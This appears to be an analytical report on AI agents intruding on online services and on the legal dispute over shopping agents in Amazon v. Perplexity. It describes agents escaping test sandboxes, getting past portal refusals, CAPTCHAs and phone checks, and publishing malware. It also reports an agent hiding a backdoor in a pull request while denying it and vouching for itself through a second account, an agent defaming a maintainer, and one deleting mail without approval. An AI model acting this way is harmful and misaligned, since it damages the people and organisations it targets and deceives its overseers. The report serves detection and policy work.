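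Hugging Face told the police and published its account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's staff only began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, about five days after the attack ended. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* similarly reports that OpenAI noticed well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

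An operator's logs help other people only if someone at the operator reads them. OpenAI had a record of everything its agents did, but Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical review found it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

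The attack involved other services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that its models had broken into four accounts on four public services, whose owners it would notify. The agents also worked from a machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, but did not compromise Modal's own systems. Several of these companies had a chance to notice something, but it was the final target that raised the alarm.

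### The Medicare portal

The Australian government took much longer to find out about an agent's activity on one of its own sites. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried to get data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal refused some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around the blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

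Emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament show how long each stage took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates in Australian time, and the durations below are calculated from them.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has entered, and OpenAI has yet to record it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI has recorded the break-in but hasn't told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
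| OpenAI's email waits in the agency's inbox | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The agency checks the report, then takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was slow to respond to the email, which went to an address for tip-offs from the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, the government services minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked that inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. But even if the agency had read the message and shut the portal within an hour, it would have saved less than six days out of 88, because the other 83 had passed before the email arrived.

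The agency could have saved far more time by noticing the break-in itself. Its portal had recorded both turning the agent away and later giving it internal files. A rule that alerted staff when a visitor was refused several times and then got through might have caught the break-in in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its systems detected nothing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

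The damage appears to have been small. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics, the names of internal files and parts of some of those files. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patients' records, and the government described the portal's contents as non-sensitive. Gallagher asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

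OpenAI's delay in reporting is harder to excuse than its delay in noticing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's explanation that the company wanted more of the facts before it told those affected, and that it had learned to notify them even with partial information. An early, incomplete warning is much more useful to a service that hasn't noticed an intruder than a complete one a month later, because staff can search their own records for the rest.

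### One hour on PyPI

PyPI removed a malicious package quickly, but people's computers had already run it. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. In one, Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, treating the registry as part of a simulation.

The agent needed an email address to get a PyPI account, but the providers it tried first required a phone number, which it couldn't get or pay for. It eventually found a free provider that let it register, and PyPI accepted the address. The phone requirement only delayed the agent, because it needed just one provider with looser rules.

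According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. In that hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to the agent, which used them to get into more of the company's systems.

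An hour is short compared with the 88 days in Australia. If the 15 systems had downloaded the package at an even rate, removing it after 15 minutes would have cut the number to about four. That likely overstates the benefit of speed, because scanners that check every new package probably download it within the first few minutes, so even a very quick removal may have come too late for the security company. Removal also did nothing about the stolen credentials, which only the security company and the services that had issued them could cancel.

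A delay before publication would have done more. PyPI could hold packages from new accounts for a few hours while scanners examined them in isolation. The registry would have to weigh the harm this would prevent against the delay for programmers with a legitimate first package and for anyone who urgently needed a security fix from a new account.

The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did much worse than PyPI at noticing the intrusion. Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. In one incident, the model had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

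### The maintainer who closed the request

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security exercise 122 times, giving agents based on seven models access to the open internet. AISI reports that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that had nothing to do with the exercise, but the project was not harmed.

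The maintainer received a pull request that hid malicious code alongside a working bug fix. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes what followed over 34 hours. A bystander read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this and replaced the code, then replaced it again after people raised more objections. The agent also used a second account to claim it had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong, and thanked that account from the first one. The maintainer closed the request, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

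GitHub had a chance to stop this earlier. Its puzzle for new users blocked the agent's first attempts to register accounts, but no puzzle appeared when the agent tried again over another connection. After that, the outcome depended on a stranger reading the code carefully and a maintainer believing the warning over two accounts that contradicted it.

The pull request gave the maintainers time to act. The agent could argue for 34 hours, but its code had no effect during that time. On PyPI, the same code would have been available immediately. The drawback is that the work falls on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. An agent can easily argue all night, and a person who has to answer ten such requests may approve one by mistake.

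Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI discovered the problem when its general monitoring showed unusual network traffic. The institute then contained the incident within about an hour.

### Two agents that people ran themselves

The agents in these cases belonged to AI companies or a government institute. Two incidents from February 2026 involved agents that individuals were running with OpenClaw.

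Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent, and the project wanted a person to understand and answer for each contribution. The agent responded with a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and speculated about his motives, and it linked to the post in the pull request discussion.

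GitHub's review system worked for the code but not for the post, which the agent published on GitHub's free website hosting without needing anyone's approval. Shambaugh wrote about the attack on his own blog, and the agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to the operator, the agent had run with little supervision and had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Shambaugh could reply to the agent's account but could not tell from the account who owned it.

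In the other incident, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, said that her agent had started deleting mail from her inbox although she had told it to wait for her approval. The agent had condensed its earlier instructions to save space and lost that instruction. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Her mail provider had no reason to intervene, because a program she had authorised was asking it to delete her own messages, and people delete their messages every day. A provider can still make such mistakes easier to undo. Gmail, for example, normally keeps deleted messages in a bin for 30 days. A provider can also let the owner stop an agent without reaching the machine it runs on. If the agent reaches the mailbox through a permission that she granted to an app, she can withdraw that permission from any device.

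### Who noticed first

| Case | Who noticed first | Time to notice | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own alert system | At most about two and a half days after entry | Intruders had read internal data and taken several credentials |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a review of its logs | Up to 54 days, and 84 for the agency | An agent had read non-public files and created a test file |
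| PyPI package | PyPI's automated security systems | About an hour | 15 systems had run the package, and one company had lost credentials |
| Organisations in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, in a review of its logs | About three months or more for the earliest | At one, intruders had reached several hundred rows of live data |
| Open-source project in AISI's test | A bystander who read the code | Within the 34 hours of attempts | Nothing, because the maintainer hadn't merged the code |
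| matplotlib | The maintainer whom the agent attacked | About a day | The post was public |
| Researcher's inbox | The owner | Probably minutes | The agent had deleted some of her mail |

The service's automated systems were the first to notice in only two of the seven cases, both at companies that deal with malicious software all the time. Detection was slowest at organisations where the intrusion caused no visible problem. Nobody at Services Australia lost money or received a complaint, whereas a bank's customer eventually notices a missing $10,000. Quiet copying of information is therefore likely to go undetected the longest, and a service can't reverse it.

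The list also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. The share of those organisations that already knew about the incident would be much better evidence of how well services detect agents than these seven cases, which became public partly because they were unusual.

### Hosted agents in laboratories and local agents at home

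The five cases from AI companies and AISI all involved hosted agents, whose operators kept records and could switch them off. The cases are therefore limited evidence about a fully local agent like the baker's.

They do provide evidence about detection by the service itself. Hugging Face found the intrusion from its own records without knowing who was behind it or which model they were using, and PyPI's systems removed the package without Anthropic's help. The bystander on GitHub had only the code to go by. All three could have done the same if the agent had been running on somebody's laptop. The laboratory agents also ran with some or all of their usual safeguards switched off, which makes them more like an open-weight model with its safeguards removed than like the assistants that companies sell to the public.

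The other two cases would have gone differently if the agents had been fully local. Services Australia and the organisations in Anthropic's tests learned of the intrusions because an operator reviewed its logs and told them. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, according to the same report of the Australian hearing. When an agent is fully local, no company has such records, and a user who sent the agent to break in has a strong reason not to report it. Going by Kwon's admission, the Medicare breach might then still be secret.

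AISI could also end its agent's campaign within an hour of discovering it. If the agent had been running locally, only its user could have done that, and the maintainer would have had to keep refusing new requests, possibly from new accounts, until the user lost interest. GitHub could have closed those accounts, but the agent had already shown that it could open more.

These cases understate how much damage a delay can do. OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said they ran every destructive command on the company's cloud systems as a simulation. An attacker who wanted to hurt Hugging Face could have used the same two and a half days to delete its data or tamper with models that other people download. The package's hour on PyPI would also have done more damage if its author had wanted to infect as many computers as possible, since he would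 probably have promoted it.

Capability has the opposite effect. The laboratories were testing some of their strongest models, including one that OpenAI never meant to release, and ran many copies at once. A small computer might manage an action every 22 seconds, but its model would choose those actions less well, and a single machine couldn't try as many routes at once as OpenAI's agents did.

The two OpenClaw cases come closer to the baker's situation, because the user controlled the agent's program and no laboratory supervised it. But neither agent is confirmed to have run fully locally, and the one that attacked Shambaugh used hosted models. Both agents also acted openly. Shambaugh found the post because the agent linked to it, and Yue saw her messages disappearing. If a local agent quietly copied files from a small organisation's website, the organisation would have to notice by itself,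 which Services Australia failed to do in June.

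## Whether a service may refuse an agent sent by its own customer

Unlike an agent that breaks into a website, the baker's agent has some claim to be let in, because she has an account with the miller and the agent uses it at her request. The miller can still block it without going to court, because American law generally lets a business choose which requests its servers answer. It is much less clear whether a court would help him if the agent's maker found a way around the block.

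The leading case on whether a service may refuse an agent sent by its own customer is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, including California.

### Whose permission counts

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 criminal law against breaking into computers. It also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The act doesn't define "without authorization", and three earlier cases shaped its meaning.

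- **Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016).** Power Ventures collected people's social media accounts on one page. With its users' consent, it also used their Facebook accounts to send advertising for itself, and it carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that this continued access was unauthorized despite the users' consent. It compared Power to someone who holds the key to a friend's safe deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can still order that person to leave.
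- **Van Buren v. United States (2021).** A police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the act covers entering parts of a system that are closed to a person, not misusing the parts that are open.
- **hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022).** hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the act probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open without logging in.

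The hiQ case is also a rare exception to a company's freedom to block. The court upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ while the lawsuit continued, because losing the profiles would probably have destroyed hiQ's business. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case closed in December 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

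Comet is a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. If a shopper asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, it works like this:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
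4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

Amazon's servers therefore exchange data only with the shopper's computer. The shopper's password also stays on that computer, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court, together with Mozilla and three other organisations.

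### From Amazon's warnings to the injunction

Amazon claimed in court filings that it put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity restored access with a software update within 24 hours, according to getcommit.dev, a vendor's blog. Amazon also demanded that Perplexity stop, and sued in November. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the complaint alleges that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and refused to stop when asked.

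On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which applies until a court decides the case. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that she relied on Power Ventures and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the CFAA and a similar California law. She barred Perplexity from sending agents into Amazon's systems or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, so Comet continued to shop on Amazon during the appeal.

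### The arguments on appeal

Amazon argued, following Power Ventures, that a shopper can consent to what happens in her own account but can't authorise another company to enter Amazon's computers after Amazon has refused it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant around the site, so its actions were Perplexity's. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

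Perplexity said that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, saying that an agent doesn't "have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also sells its own AI shopping assistant, so it had a commercial reason to refuse a rival's, regardless of the security risk.

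The EFF agreed with Perplexity about access and added that most Amazon pages are public, so under hiQ they have no access barrier to bypass. That argument is weak here because the Assistant was also buying things through shoppers' accounts, which require a login.

The EFF's warning about other software is much stronger. If a website's objection were enough to make a tool illegal, website owners could threaten the makers of password managers and screen readers. In 2020 Facebook used anti-hacking law to threaten the makers of a browser that changed how its site looked. Researchers would be at risk too. ProPublica, a news organisation, once used a program that imitated an ordinary shopper to show that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out in a separate brief that many tools for journalism and research depend, as Comet does, on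 users who volunteer access to their own accounts.

The judges heard the case on 11 June in Seattle. One of them, Eric Tung, suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. That would put Perplexity in the same position as the man with the shotgun. Tung added that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy.

### The ruling of 4 August

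The three judges sided with Perplexity and threw out the injunction. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the decision rested on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read that word to mean a person or a company. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Van Buren had treated access as entering a computer system. The shopper had entered Amazon's system, while Perplexity had received screenshots from the shopper's computer and sent back instructions, which didn't amount to entering it.

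The judges distinguished Power Ventures because its facts were different. According to Cooley, Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. California's law defines access more broadly, but the judges held that it also applies to the person who gains or causes access, so Amazon's claim under it would probably fail too.

The lawyer McCarthy (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The judges were concerned that Amazon's interpretation of the statute could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents.

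I find the reasoning about access convincing for Comet, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on which machine sends the request. Perplexity chooses each click regardless of whether it sends the instruction to the shopper's laptop or to a rented browser in a data centre. The shopper's request and the item Amazon ships are also the same.

Amazon also failed to show that it would suffer serious harm without the injunction. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges thought this argument weak and abstract. Its cybersecurity evidence did not persuade them either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month after the hearing, and the law firm Bristows wonders whether the judges would have seen the cybersecurity evidence differently after that attack.

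On 18 August Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes its argument that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on 10 September. The lawsuit continues before the trial court, which still has to decide on a full record whether Amazon wins.

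### Hosted agents and autonomous ones

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Their ruling covers one product under the two computer-access laws, based on the evidence so far. Cooley notes that the result could change if an AI company controlled its agent more closely or if its servers communicated directly with the website. Many hosted agents do communicate with websites directly from the company's servers. The table applies the judges' reasoning to the kinds of agent this report has described.

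| Agent | What contacts the shop | Is the maker safe from a CFAA claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant | The shopper's computer | Probably, after this ruling |
| One of OpenAI's dots, using its customer's connected computer | The customer's computer | Probably, because the facts are close to Comet's |
| A dot or Meta's Muse, using a cloud browser | A browser that the AI company runs | Uncertain, and closer to Power Ventures |
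| The baker's fully local agent | Her laptop | Very likely, because its developers receive nothing and send nothing |

This gives AI companies a legal reason to send requests through their customers' computers. Agents that work this way are also the hardest for bot management software to recognise, so a shop has the weakest legal position against the agents it is least able to block. Amazon used a technical block to cut off Muse in September. If Meta had found a way round it, Amazon would have had a better argument against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

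The ruling also leaves a gap for agents that go beyond their instructions. The judges noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs the user's direction. Suppose the baker asks her agent for the miller's wholesale prices, and it guesses his administrator password to get them. The agent isn't a person, so it can't violate the CFAA. The baker didn't intend a break-in, and the developer of the agent's program never contacted the miller's site. Possibly nobody would be liable under the act, although the miller could still try to sue for negligence. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, but the ruling didn't need to answer that question.

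### Contract terms that ban agents

In a footnote, the judges said their decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Amazon already has such terms. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that they apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent" and not to third parties like Perplexity.

Contract law is an awkward alternative for Amazon. It could sue a shopper for letting Comet buy a kettle, but it would struggle to prove more than a trivial loss, and it would be suing its own customer. Its terms of use are more useful as grounds for suspending her account, but Amazon would then lose her other orders, and the same software would keep working in other customers' accounts.

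If the agent's maker opened its own accounts with the service and accepted the terms, it could be liable for breaking them, as hiQ was. Otherwise, the service might argue that the maker wrongfully induced customers to break their contracts. California's law on interference with property would help the service less. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the state's supreme court required some damage to the computers or impairment of how they worked, and an agent that loads pages at a human pace causes neither.

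The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's post, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket brokers with automated buying software. He asks whether Amazon might likewise win on another theory. He also warns that relying on terms of service is dangerous, because people who don't check whether each site permits their software could break a contract without knowing it.

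### When a customer should be able to send an agent

These cases concern what existing law allows. *Delegation Rights* considers who should decide whether a customer may use an agent in her own account, and compares three answers using an economic model. The model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each invests in making the arrangement work before they bargain over the gains, so each has to worry about how much the others can later demand.

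In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent that reorders flour would create $120 of value, and adapting it to the miller's shop would cost its maker $45. The bargaining rule in *Delegation Rights* is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join the deal.

- **The platform decides.** Nothing works unless all three agree, so whoever joins last adds the full $120. Each party is last in a third of the possible orders and gets $40. The maker would lose $5, so it never builds the agent.
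- **The user decides.** The miller can't refuse, so the baker and the maker don't need his agreement, and they get $60 each. The maker gains $15. But suppose the agent will leak other customers' data, at a cost to them of $90, unless the maker spends $10 on preventing it. The maker doesn't bear that cost and saves the $10. Overall, the agent does $15 more harm than good.
- **Certified agents have a right to enter.** The miller must admit the agent if the maker has spent the $10, and may refuse it otherwise. With the certificate, the maker gains $5. Without it, the maker is back to losing $5. It pays for the protection, and the agent creates $65 of value after all costs.

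*Delegation Rights* calls the last arrangement certified delegation. To qualify, an agent would need the user's explicit permission, which she could revoke, and would have to keep auditable records and respect rate limits. The right would not cover an agent that bypasses security or exceeds what the user herself may do. The model favours users most where their effort and the agent's skill create most of the value, and it favours platforms where identity checks or other people's privacy matter more. By that reasoning, a shop should admit agents more readily than a social network should.

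If the certificate cost $20 in the example, the maker would lose $5 and give up, even though the agent would still create $55 of value. A platform that wrote the standard could therefore shut out rivals by making certification expensive, and critics already raise this objection to Cloudflare's control over its own list. *Delegation Rights* describes its simulations as illustrations, not estimates from any real dispute, so they can't show how much Amazon's shoppers would gain.

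### Europe and the United Kingdom

European payment law contains something close to certified delegation. Under EU rules, which the UK adopted and kept, a customer can let a licensed company read her payment account or start payments from it. Her bank may refuse that company only for objective reasons, backed by evidence, that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access. An agent maker could therefore claim a right to enter a customer's account in Germany, but only if it were licensed. JPMorgan denies that right in the United States.

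Outside payments, customers have narrower rights. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give customers and the companies they authorise continuous access to the data the customers generate. That could help an agent read an order history, but it doesn't clearly entitle the agent to place an order. Competition law can go further when the platform is dominant. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that a dominant company can abuse its position by refusing to let another company's app work with a platform it has opened to others. The company can still refuse if admitting the app would compromise the platform's security. An agent maker could make the same argument against a dominant shop, which would then need evidence of a security problem, as Amazon did in the Ninth Circuit.

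In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the same court held that a website can use contract terms to restrict how others use a database that copyright and database rights don't protect. As in the United States, those terms bind only someone who has accepted them.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning might not carry over to British computer-crime law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who makes a computer perform any function in order to gain unauthorised access or to enable it. An agent's maker could in principle be covered for enabling access, even if the shopper enters the site. But a prosecutor would have to show that the access was unauthorised and that the maker knew it. The act creates crimes but no right to sue, so a shop couldn't use it to get the kind of order Amazon wanted.

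### What the ruling takes away from services

The ruling does not require Amazon to admit Comet. Amazon can still block it, slow it down, ask the shopper to confirm a purchase on her phone or close her account. But in the western states, at least for now, Amazon has lost an early court order against the maker of an agent that works through its customer's computer. Courts elsewhere in the country can decide differently.

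The remedy Amazon lost matters little against deliberate crime. A fraudster who advertises a flat he doesn't own would not obey an injunction anyway. An intruder who steals a password still accesses a computer without authorization, so the CFAA remains available against him whether he uses an agent or types every command himself. The remedy Amazon lost works mainly against an identifiable company with a reputation and money to lose, and such a company is more likely to be in a commercial dispute with the service than to be attacking it.

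The loss matters more when an honest company's agent is unsafe. Suppose hidden text exploited a flaw like the one Brave exposed in Comet and made 10,000 shoppers' browsers buy from the miller's shop. He would want a single court order requiring the maker to fix or withdraw the software everywhere. Without it, he has to recognise and refuse each hijacked browser himself, while every other shop stays exposed to the same flaw. He could still ask the maker to act, and most companies would. He could also sue for negligence, a question the judges left open. His chance of getting an urgent order would then depend on records of hijacked purchases, which Amazon didn't have in the case against Comet.
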